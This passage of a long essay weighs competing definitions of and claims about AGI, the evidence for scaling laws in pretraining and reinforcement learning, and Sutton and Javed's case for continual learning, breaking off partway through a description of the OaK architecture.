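Requiring human-level performance at every task is coherent even if a system's abilities are jagged, because its weakest ability determines whether it meets the standard. But jaggedness makes partial progress hard to interpret. Before Astra's release, Brockman said he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI. Even if a system had reached human level at 80% of tasks, we would not know how close it was to human level at the rest. A single advance might fix all the remaining failures if they came from an inability to retain what the system learned, but if each had a separate cause, fixing the last few might take longer than all the earlier progress.

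### Claims that AGI is already here

The most careful claim of this kind appeared in a February 2026 comment in *Nature* by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. They began from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they looked for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for real competence within each. They did not require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like design or superhuman ability, since no person has all of these.

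Chen and his colleagues then considered three levels of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation, the next is expert performance such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that leading language models had reached the first two, and did not think it fair to require the third of machines when few people reach it. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and his colleagues want the same rule for AI.

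Jaggedness weakens this comparison. Human abilities tend to come together, so when a person wins an olympiad medal, we can infer that she can do many other things, such as remember a manager's correction the next day. A language model can win the same medal and still fail to retain the correction. Equal performance on a test may therefore be weaker evidence of *general* ability in a machine, and it is fair to ask for more evidence.

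The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a related objection in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He argued that a large enough look-up table could produce all the right answers without being intelligent, so it matters how a system produces them. This challenges the claim that language models are intelligent, but not the claim that they are AGI if AGI means only the ability to do certain work, because a table that did the work would qualify. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes Chen and his colleagues for slipping between "general intelligence" and "AGI", and the difference matters for this objection.

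They also answer the complaint that models need far more data than children do. They point out that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took one year. This is true as long as the rules stay the same. If the rules changed every month, as the demands of a job sometimes do, the fast learner would be the better player most of the time.

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI laboratories use, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved. He meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, a much lower bar that requires neither broad ability nor lasting success. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. In September 2026 he said again that AGI had arrived, and Marcus complained that he "gave no evidence and no definitions", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang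 declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Marcus thinks Astra meets one or two of the ten points in his own definition.

At Astra's launch, Brockman told journalists that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI's launch materials made no such claim. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly described AGI as at best "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

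Brockman offered no definition of general intelligence that anyone could check. Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, a system must outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra's published scores of 59% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41% on workflows fall well short of showing that it does.

### Moving the goalposts

Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the field used to redraw the line between humans and machines after every advance to keep the two apart, but the leading laboratories now try to erase it. The standard for general intelligence can therefore be lowered as well as raised.

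A test of intelligence is different from a definition of it. People once took skill at chess as a sign of broad intelligence. Deep Blue then beat the world champion and could do nothing else, which showed that chess was a poor sign. People could drop chess as a test after that without changing their idea of intelligence. But it would be evasion to add a requirement merely because a machine had met the previous one, particularly if ordinary people would fail the new one. Chen and his colleagues reasonably object to critics who demand that AI never make mistakes.

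The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs Chollet's puzzle tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation calls Astra's near-perfect best score a major milestone but declines to call the model AGI, because the test consists of closed games with fixed rules. It had already said when it launched the test that a top score would not prove AGI. It also reports that one of its predictions failed. It had expected AI systems to need more moves than people even in games they could solve, but Astra used fewer than the typical human tester on 96% of levels.

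ARC Prize replaces each test as models master it and has not said what result would persuade it that a system is AGI. Its tests can show that a system falls short, but passing all of them would not establish that the system is AGI. A sceptic who relies on these tests should be ready to say what else AGI requires.

Definitions of AGI can also become easier to meet during an argument. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and his colleagues first define AGI by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for physical skills as a bias in favour of humans. Goertzel, by contrast, may have made his definition harder to meet. He told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. His earlier definition with Legg required only the cognitive tasks that people typically manage, so his standard is now higher if most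 people lack the spark he has in mind.

Gubrud's 1997 definition already included the word "acquire", so the demand for lasting learning was not invented recently to exclude language models. Whether the demand is fair depends on whether one is asking about having a general mind or about doing paid work. David Duffy, also writing at Daily Nous, compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that severely damages memory, and doubts that such deficits rule out general intelligence. Most of us would agree with him about the patients. But someone who could form no new memories would struggle to keep the clerk's job, and the same deficit can rule out most other paid work.

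### Standards of evidence

Some of these disputes continue because nobody agreed beforehand on what would count as evidence. Sarma and colleagues find that the field lacks lasting benchmarks, independent checks of influential forecasting models, and resolved forecasts that would show whose judgement to trust.

Astra's launch is an example. ARC Prize tested the model with two harnesses, and its best score was 62.7% with the first and 99.9% with the second, which let it keep its hidden reasoning between moves. OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that an earlier model's low scores reflected the test's settings. The second harness makes the comparison with people fairer, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago, while the first treats every company's model alike. ARC Prize now publishes both results.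 OpenAI also revised five of its published figures after the launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

People who accept the charter's definition could settle much of this in advance. They could choose a sample of occupations, decide which workers to compare the system with, fix the harness and the amount of supervision, and have someone other than the developer run the trial for several months. Brockman and Marcus might then at least be arguing about the same result. But such a trial would not settle the argument between Chen and Maudlin, who could agree about every answer a model gives and still disagree about whether answers alone can show that it is intelligent.

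## The case that scale is enough

Supporters of the scale hypothesis largely agree on how to reach AGI, however they define it. They think developers should take a simple, general learning method and run it with far more computation and data, rather than design reasoning or common sense by hand. One argument for this comes from the history of AI, and another from what a system has to learn to predict text well.

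### Methods that use more computation

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, set out the historical argument. He observed the same sequence in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped for a while, but then progress stalled and a method that relied on massive search or learning overtook these programs. Deep Blue, for example, won by deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess.

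Sutton explains this by the exponentially falling cost of computation. Researchers who treat their computing power as fixed can improve a system only by adding human knowledge to it. But within a few years they have far more computing power, and systems full of human knowledge tend to use it poorly.

Sutton's comparison of methods is a reason to bet on search and learning over hand-built knowledge, but it doesn't show that any particular learning method will produce a general system. He also wanted agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". Language models fit both descriptions, since a general method produces them from a huge store of human discoveries. Sutton now doubts that they are the right path.

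### What prediction requires

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made the other argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020. Gwern describes a model that learns to predict text one character at a time. When it guesses at random, its error is 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. Its sentences begin to make sense at around 2 bits, while people predict text with an error of about 0.7 bits.

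The remaining errors are rare but hard to remove. In a sentence about Janelle and her ice cream, a model that always predicts "she" gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that picks "he" or "she" at random. To improve slightly further, the model may need to know that ice cream left in a freezer doesn't melt, or that a character who died ten sentences ago can't answer the door. Gwern concludes that the last small improvements require the deepest understanding, because a model can make them only by learning what the writers knew.

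A small model with little data will probably memorise sums instead, because storing thousands of them takes less room than storing a method of addition. But a model can't store every sum on the internet, and eventually a general method predicts better and takes up less space. Gwern thinks the same pressure produces the ability to learn. GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than GPT-2, could learn a new task from a few examples in its context, although nobody had designed it to.

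Gwern calls this the strong scaling hypothesis. In the weak version, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind, researchers still have to find the right algorithm for each part of a brain-like system before scaling it up. Gwern names Sutskever and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, as believers in scaling, though Sutskever has since changed his emphasis.

Gwern also explains why the argument once seemed unconvincing. A perfect predictor of text would have to understand a great deal, but that doesn't mean anyone could build one. AIXI, a theoretical agent, would also be intelligent if anyone could build it. Good enough prediction might require more text than exists, or an impossibly large model. Scaling laws are the main evidence that it requires neither.

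### Scaling laws

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower average loss means better prediction. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and colleagues measured this loss for models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The loss fell smoothly as a power of model size, data and compute. Doubling the number of parameters cut it by about 5%, as long as neither data nor compute was the limiting factor.

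The proportions of the network hardly mattered. Larger models also needed less data than smaller ones to reach the same loss, which is relevant to the complaint that language models learn inefficiently.

Kaplan and colleagues advised anyone with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced the difference partly to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same schedule in every run, which made shorter runs look less effective than they could have been.

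Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice on DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. For the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. They also proposed a formula for the loss:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by using a finite model, and the third is the loss added by using a finite number of training tokens. These two terms make up the reducible loss, the part that scale can remove.

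Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so for a fixed budget C, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. The best model size can be found by replacing D with C / (6N) in the loss formula and minimizing the loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)). Since α and β are nearly equal, the exponent is close to zero, and the ratio stays almost the same at any budget.

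The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published graph and refitted the formula.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit worse. The corrected constants give a ratio of about 20, so the practical advice still holds, but the formula had contained a serious error for two years.

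### Ten times and a thousand times the compute

If developers divide their compute in the best way, the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the corrected constants, the exponent is −0.178, so ten times the compute leaves 66% of the reducible loss, and a thousand times leaves 29%. The table applies this to Chinchilla. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens that actually come next.

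| Compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 0.157 | 1.974 | 13.9% |
| 10 times | 0.104 | 1.921 | 14.6% |
| 1,000 times | 0.046 | 1.863 | 15.5% |
| No limit | 0 | 1.817 | 16.2% |

A thousandfold increase in compute removes most of the loss that scale can remove, but a sceptic can point out that the total, in the last column, falls by less than 6%. A supporter can reply that small gains accumulate over a long text. Over 1,000 tokens, the model with a thousand times Chinchilla's compute gives the real text a probability about 10^48 times higher than Chinchilla does.

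These figures depend on the fit. The original constants would leave 70% and 34% of the reducible loss instead of 66% and 29%. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits the formula to results from a different collection of text and gets 0.353 for both exponents, which gives almost the same decline as the corrected constants. The floor, E, is harder to establish. Besiroglu and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.03, not much smaller than the 0.046 that remains in the third row, so after a thousandfold increase we would barely know how much was left to gain.

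Loss does seem to fall predictably with scale, but a formula that fits one range of compute well may not be accurate beyond it. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted the Chinchilla formula to the runs in Hoffmann's data that used less compute, then used it to predict the loss of runs with 50 times more. The predictions were noticeably worse than the fit to the full data. Li and Maddison's own formula, which also accounts for how many examples a model processes between updates, worked better at up to 1,000 times the compute, though on models of no more than 2 billion parameters.

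### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Supporters now extend the argument to reinforcement learning (RL), which used to be a small part of training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, and that OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1.

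Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) finding out whether RL also follows predictable curves. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 maths problems but held back 1,000 of these for testing. Every 100 steps, the model tried each held-back problem 16 times, and they recorded how often it succeeded. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

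R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, and M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B controls how steeply the curve rises. (A and B are unrelated to the constants in the loss formula.) If B is 1, the model has made 91% of its gain at ten times M and 99% at a hundred times M. In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the results from the next 50,000 followed it closely.

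The curve makes RL more predictable, but it shows that more RL of the same kind eventually stops helping. Different training recipes had different ceilings, and some that did better with little compute did worse with a lot. In one case, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger models help too. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, notes that a much larger model in this study overtook the small one with a sixth of the RL compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) predicts the reward after RL from model size, pretraining data and RL compute together. A defender of scale can therefore argue that the ceiling is specific to each model and rises with the next one.

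These curves measure success on problems like those in training, and general intelligence requires more than that. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, gave two models, Qwen and Gemma, the same RL training in mathematics. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding programming problems to Qwen's training made it better at programming, but not at every task. Cheng and colleagues also found that forecasts of later performance were more reliable for some subjects and training mixtures than for others.

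A model can also use more computation when it answers, by reasoning at greater length or making several attempts. If it has a 1% chance of solving a problem, and a program can recognise the right answer, 1,000 independent attempts will almost certainly solve it. But more attempts don't help with problems the model can't solve at all. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, the base version of Qwen used by Cheng and colleagues succeeded in 3.8% of single attempts and solved 34% of the puzzles within 1,024 attempts. If it had a 3.8% chance on every puzzle, it would have solved practically all of them, so most of its successes must have come from a minority of the puzzles.

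RL on mathematics raised these figures to 9.9% and 51%, so training can extend what a model solves within a given number of attempts. Cheng and colleagues more often found, especially in mathematics, that RL improved single attempts but reduced the number of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. RL had made the model favour fewer strategies, which helps when one of them works but makes the model less likely to solve problems that need a different one.

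### From prediction to ability

The scaling laws for pretraining predict only loss, so the case for scale also has to show that better prediction leads to general ability. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a sceptical essay from the years after GPT-3, accepts that people would make wonderful things with larger models but denies that the models would be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not. It predicts that they would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but that little would come of this. Later models' results in mathematics are strong evidence against that forecast, but those models were also trained with reinforcement learning, so their results don't show what larger pretraining runs would have achieved alone.

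The best-known dispute about this step began in 2022, when Jason Wei and his colleagues described "emergent abilities", which were absent in small models, present in larger ones, and could not be predicted by extending the small models' results. On some arithmetic tasks, performance stayed near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rose sharply. This encouraged supporters of scale, who could hope that any missing ability would appear in a larger model. It also worried people concerned about safety, because a dangerous ability might appear just as unpredictably.

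In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from how the answers were scored. Suppose an addition problem has a five-digit answer and counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 60% of the time will score about 8% if its errors are independent. At 80% per digit it will score about 33%, and at 95% about 77%. Accuracy per digit improves steadily, but the score appears to jump. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

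A sharp rise in a score need not mean a sharp change inside the model. But a firm can't use an invoice with only four out of five digits correct, so the jump still matters to the firm. To predict the jump from the loss, one would need to know how the loss relates to accuracy on each digit and how many digits the task requires. Nobody has that information for a task like processing invoices. Neither side of the debate showed that *every* ability people have will appear at some attainable loss.

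There is a particular reason to doubt that scale would give a model the clerk's growing sense of which customers are awkward. Training on prediction rewards a model for learning what writers put into text, but people never write down much of what they learn at work. It also rewards learning from earlier parts of a document to predict later parts, which helps explain why models are good at using their context. But it gives no obvious reward for carrying a lesson from one session to the next.

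Better average performance may also leave gaps. An economist's commentary published by Econlib in early 2026 describes a model by Joshua Gans in which more scale fills in a landscape of known points. The average gap shrinks, but users keep running into the gaps that remain. The model is an economic theory, not a measurement of language models, but it shows that average performance can improve steadily while remaining jagged.

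### Text, money and power

The inputs could also run out. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and his colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the stock of usable public text written by people was around 300 trillion tokens. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if the trend continued. In one of Hoffmann and colleagues' projections, a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 292 trillion tokens, roughly the whole stock. Training it would take about 1.75 × 10^28 operations, or 30,000 times Chinchilla's compute.

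According to the loss formula, a shortage of text at that point would add little to the loss. With the corrected constants and 300 trillion tokens, the penalty for finite data is only about 0.01, compared with 0.157 for Chinchilla's whole reducible loss. But this estimate extrapolates far beyond the training runs used to fit the formula, and it treats every token as equally useful. A trillion more tokens of ordinary web pages might hardly affect the average loss, while a much smaller amount of text about rare and difficult work could greatly improve a model's ability to do that work.

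Developers can also make their own data. A model can write solutions to mathematical problems, a program can throw out the wrong ones, and the next model can learn from the rest. RL does something similar, and Khatri and colleagues reused the same problems many times. This works best where a program can check the answer. It is harder to see how a program could check advice on handling a difficult customer, and a model trained on unchecked text from other models may inherit their mistakes.

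Power and money also limit scale. Suppose that each chip does 10^15 useful operations per second, draws 2 kilowatts including cooling, and costs $50,000 with its share of the building. Doing 1.75 × 10^28 operations in 100 days would then take about 2 million chips, 4 gigawatts and $100 billion. A few companies or governments could pay for that, and Econlib reported that private AI investment in the United States alone could exceed $100 billion a year. Doing a thousand times as many operations in the same time on the same hardware would require around 4,000 gigawatts, more than the world's average electricity output. That increase in computation would leave 29% of whatever reducible loss remained.

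Supporters answer that hardware will improve. Sutton's argument depends on computation getting cheaper, and better algorithms let developers achieve more with each operation. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size and training settings for RL also follow power laws in compute, so developers can use small runs to plan large ones and waste less. These are good reasons to expect more progress from scale. But whether scale is enough then depends on how quickly costs fall relative to how much computation is needed, and nobody knows how much is needed.

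### What scale leaves out

The hypothesis can't be refuted if its supporters count every successful addition as scale, including tools and stored notes, and the Bitter Lesson doesn't specify which additions count. In a comment on the Econlib article, Brent Buckner points out that a call for better learning algorithms does not refute Sutton. He is right, because Sutton recommends general methods, and a better learning algorithm could be one. But someone who thinks today's systems lack an essential learning algorithm can then accept the Bitter Lesson in full, so the lesson gives little support to the claim that today's methods are sufficient.

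In the self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Boris Kriuk (2026) objects that scale has never worked alone. He argues that people still choose the data, define the rewards and design the tests, and that this work has grown along with the models. He gives no careful count of it, and laboratories have also hired more people because they sell more products. Still, anyone who claims that scale is sufficient should state how much of this human work they are assuming.

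A testable version of the hypothesis would specify the method in advance. Developers would train a large neural network before release, first on prediction and then on rewards, and then fix its weights. They could make every stage larger, let the model compute for longer and give it ordinary software tools, but they could not add a separately designed world model or let the model change its weights as a result of its own work. If they spent a thousand times more on such a system and it still couldn't keep the clerk's job, supporters would have to concede that scale is not enough at any budget we are likely to see.

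Khatri and colleagues' curves can be used to classify smaller improvements. A change that makes the curve steeper without moving its ceiling produces the same result sooner, much as extra compute would. A change that raises the ceiling for a given model lets it reach a level of performance that more RL with the old recipe never would. By this standard, the more precise arithmetic in the last layer does not count as scale, though hardly anyone would call it a missing ingredient of intelligence. To refute the hypothesis, a change would therefore have to raise the ceiling and also give the model an ability that larger models trained with the old recipe could not reach.

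Notes are the hardest addition to classify. If a model writes better notes because it is larger or has had more RL, that is a success for scale. A harness looks more like the hand-built knowledge that Sutton warned against when engineers have decided what it records about each customer and when it shows that to the model. Many systems combine the two, so anyone who cites their success as evidence for scale should also report how the model performs when it manages its notes without the engineers' help.

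## The case for continuous learning from feedback

Stored notes let a model use old lessons without changing its weights, but Rich Sutton thinks a system should keep learning for as long as it runs. He and his former student Khurram Javed defended this view in 2026 in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton complained that a language model's weights "never change" in use, and found it strange that anyone expects a PhD's expertise from something that has stopped learning.

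People who share this complaint may be defending any of three claims: that a system's weights must keep changing after release, that its knowledge must come from the results of its own actions and not from imitating people, or that the feedback must come through a body in the physical world. Each could be true without the others.

Sutton and Javed say that the weights must keep changing. Javed accepts that context can hold some of what a system learns, but thinks it only lets a model respond in ways that training has already prepared. As an example of deeper change, he describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to walk by watching their feet.

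In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Sutton argue for learning from actions rather than imitation. In a footnote, they allow an agent to adapt by any means, including through its context, so its weights need not change. A chess program that learned by playing against itself and then stopped learning would have gained its knowledge from its own actions, but its weights would no longer change.

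The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1990 that an intelligent system must ground its representations in the physical world, but Sutton says a learning agent could operate entirely on the internet, for example by routing packets of data and getting better at it. Many of Sutton and Javed's examples do involve bodies. Nobody can tell a child which muscles to move to say "Paris", and if Javed copied Sutton's exact movements, the sound would be different. These examples show that some skills require practice, but not that every general system needs a body.

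### A world bigger than any agent

The main theoretical argument for never-ending learning is Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024), which holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Sutton finds this obvious because the world contains other agents. If the two largest systems in the world are equally complex, neither can hold a full model of the other. Every agent therefore has to approximate the world, and its approximation should suit the part of the world it is in now.

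A toy case shows why this favours updating. Suppose an agent splits its time equally between two places and must predict a quantity that is 0 in one and 10 in the other. It can store only one number, which it uses as its prediction. The best fixed prediction is 5, with a squared error of 25 at every step. An agent that moves its prediction halfway towards each new observation makes a large error each time it switches places, but the error shrinks quickly. Its average squared error is below 25 if it stays in each place for at least six steps, and about 1.3 if it stays for 100.

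However, an agent with room for two numbers could store both 0 and 10, check where it is, and never learn again. A fixed rule that predicts whatever the agent saw last would also beat the halfway rule over 100 steps, and it needs only a short context. The big world hypothesis is therefore a better argument for adapting than for changing weights. The case for changing weights also requires that what an agent meets in a new part of the world is too extensive, or too unlike its training, for context to handle.

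*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this view with the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that the internal representations of large models converge on a shared picture of reality. If that is right, an agent trained in enough simulated worlds should be able to work in the real one without further learning. But if the world is too big for this to work, the agent has to keep choosing what to retain and what to forget.

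Huang challenged Javed and Sutton, saying that some of the newer self-driving companies train their cars mainly in simulation and that developers can make as many synthetic worlds as they like. Javed replied that engineers keep finding and fixing gaps between the simulator and the road, and he wants the agent to do this itself. His other example is a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Unless the drone can learn by flying, an expert has to understand the problem well enough to produce the right training data. He and Sutton approve of simulators that an agent builds from its own experience. Their argument is mostly that the agent should do this work instead of engineers, which may not matter to a company that can afford the engineers.

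*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothesis a mathematical form. It treats the agent as part of its environment, whereas earlier versions put an artificial limit on the agent, such as a cap on its memory. The agent occupies a finite region of the environment, so however much it grows, the environment is still larger. The paper's example of such an environment is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells that follow simple rules and can carry out any computation.

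They also give the agent an unusual goal, which they call interactivity:

I = K(future) − K(future | past)

K is, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence, here the agent's next stretch of observations and actions. In K(future | past), the program can also use everything that happened before. An agent scores almost nothing if it repeats one action, because its future is simple, or if it acts at random, because its past does not help to predict its future. A high score requires complicated behaviour that follows from the agent's experience.

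Because K is uncomputable, Lewandowski and colleagues substitute prediction errors. The score becomes the squared errors the agent would make if its predictor froze now, minus those it makes while the predictor keeps learning. They prove that an agent pursuing this score is suboptimal if it stops learning. But the proof depends on the goal, since freezing the predictor makes the two sets of errors identical and the score zero. A firm wants results such as correct invoices rather than interactivity, and the theorem doesn't establish whether a frozen system can produce them. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate, without proof, that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity could learn any other behaviour that needs no more of it, which would connect the theorem to useful work.

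### Experience instead of imitation

Silver and Sutton think that developers have used, or soon will have used, most of the human-written text good enough to improve a strong model, and that no existing text contains discoveries nobody has made. Their main example of learning from feedback is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

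They expect an agent to have one long stream of experience instead of separate short conversations, so a health assistant could follow someone's sleep and diet for months. The agent would act on the world directly, perhaps by operating a telescope or running an experiment. It would reason about the consequences of its actions, possibly in forms unlike human language, and its rewards would come from their results.

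The change in rewards, from expert judgements to consequences, matters most for Silver and Sutton's argument. If an expert reads cake recipes and scores them, an agent trained on the scores cannot discover a good recipe that the expert underrates. If people eat the cake and report whether they liked it, the reward can favour a recipe that the expert would have rejected. People still provide the feedback, but they are reporting a consequence. Silver and Sutton make a similar point about reasoning. A system trained to imitate experts 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits, and one from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each explanation by testing ideas against the world.

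These arguments are mostly about surpassing people. Silver and Sutton accept that imitation is enough to reproduce many human abilities at a competent level. If AGI means matching a typical skilled adult, they have not shown that it requires learning from experience. Their case is much stronger if AGI must make discoveries like those of the best scientists.

They are also vague about how to choose the rewards. In their sketch, a user asks to get fitter, a neural network builds a reward from heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's satisfaction gradually corrects the network. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, an essay on a personal blog, objects that they do not explain how this would work, or which signal should win when two conflict. For instance, someone training for a race may sleep badly for a month, and the network would have to determine whether that was a failure.

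### Six months in a job

By June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel had spent over 100 hours trying to make language models tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays for his podcast (Patel, 2025). He rated them five out of ten at these tasks, and they did not improve. His human editors had become very good because they noticed many small things about what he and the audience liked. He thinks people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements, and less because of raw intelligence.

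He compares prompting a model to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A student plays until her first mistake, then the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student. That student reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became.

When Patel rewrote a bad paragraph and told the model why, its next suggestions could be good, but the lesson, like the one about the Lyon invoice, did not outlast the session. Summaries preserved only some of it. His coding assistant would sometimes undo an optimisation they had worked hard on, because its summary had left out the reason for it. Patel was using the models of mid-2025. Their successors may well do better on the first day, but his complaint is about what happens over the following six months.

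He expected that without further progress in AI, fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. He also gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. The effects could then be sudden, because copies of one model could work in every profession and pool what they learned.

Two readers questioned whether this would take a big invention. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that RL could do the same. Current models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he considers these differences of degree. He thought that fine-tuning with a little RL would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, and that nobody had yet made this easy to use. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*,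 described a gradual route in which developers train a model every week, and later every day, on data from its work. Both accept that learning on the job is useful, but if they are right, it may come from many improvements to current methods rather than from the new kind of system that Sutton wants.

### Learning from one moment to the next

An agent in a long stream of experience needs to learn before it knows how everything turned out. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton developed in the 1980s, makes this possible by comparing each prediction with the one that follows it:

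V(s) ← V(s) + η × [r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the total future reward that the agent predicts from its current situation, s. The agent then receives a reward, r, and enters a new situation, s′. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expression in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, which is positive if things are going better than the agent predicted. The step size η determines how far the agent corrects its prediction.

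Suppose an agent sends an invoice without an order number, the customer queries it, and settling the query costs the firm €10. Let η be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let both predictions start at zero. The table covers two such invoices.

| Step | Error | Updated prediction |
|---|---|---|
| First invoice: from sent to queried | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | Sent: 0 |
| First invoice: from queried to settled | −10 + 0 − 0 = −10 | Queried: −5 |
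| Second invoice: from sent to queried | 0 + 0.9 × (−5) − 0 = −4.5 | Sent: −2.25 |
| Second invoice: from queried to settled | −10 + 0 − (−5) = −5 | Queried: −7.5 |

As soon as the customer complains about the second invoice, the agent lowers its prediction for sending such invoices, before the firm has paid anything. If every invoice went this way, the predictions would approach −10 for a queried invoice and −9 for one just sent. The agent could then compare −9 with its prediction for looking up the order number first, and choose the action with the higher prediction. If the customer stopped complaining, the same rule would raise the predictions again, whereas an agent whose learning had been frozen would keep its low predictions.

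When a neural network computes V, the update changes each weight in proportion to the error and to how strongly that weight affects V(s). The update needs only the latest event, so the agent doesn't have to store its past.

### OaK and Oak Lab

Predictions from one moment to the next are a slow way to plan a month's billing. Sutton's OaK architecture, short for Options and Knowledge, is a design for an agent that develops larger units of thought by itself. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of his talk, lists five steps. An invoicing agent might go through them like this:

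1. It constructs a feature, something it can detect, such as whether a customer has confirmed the order number.
2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature true.
3. It learns an option, which is a way of behaving that completes the subtask and then stops. Here the option is to search the old correspondence and phone the customer if that fails.
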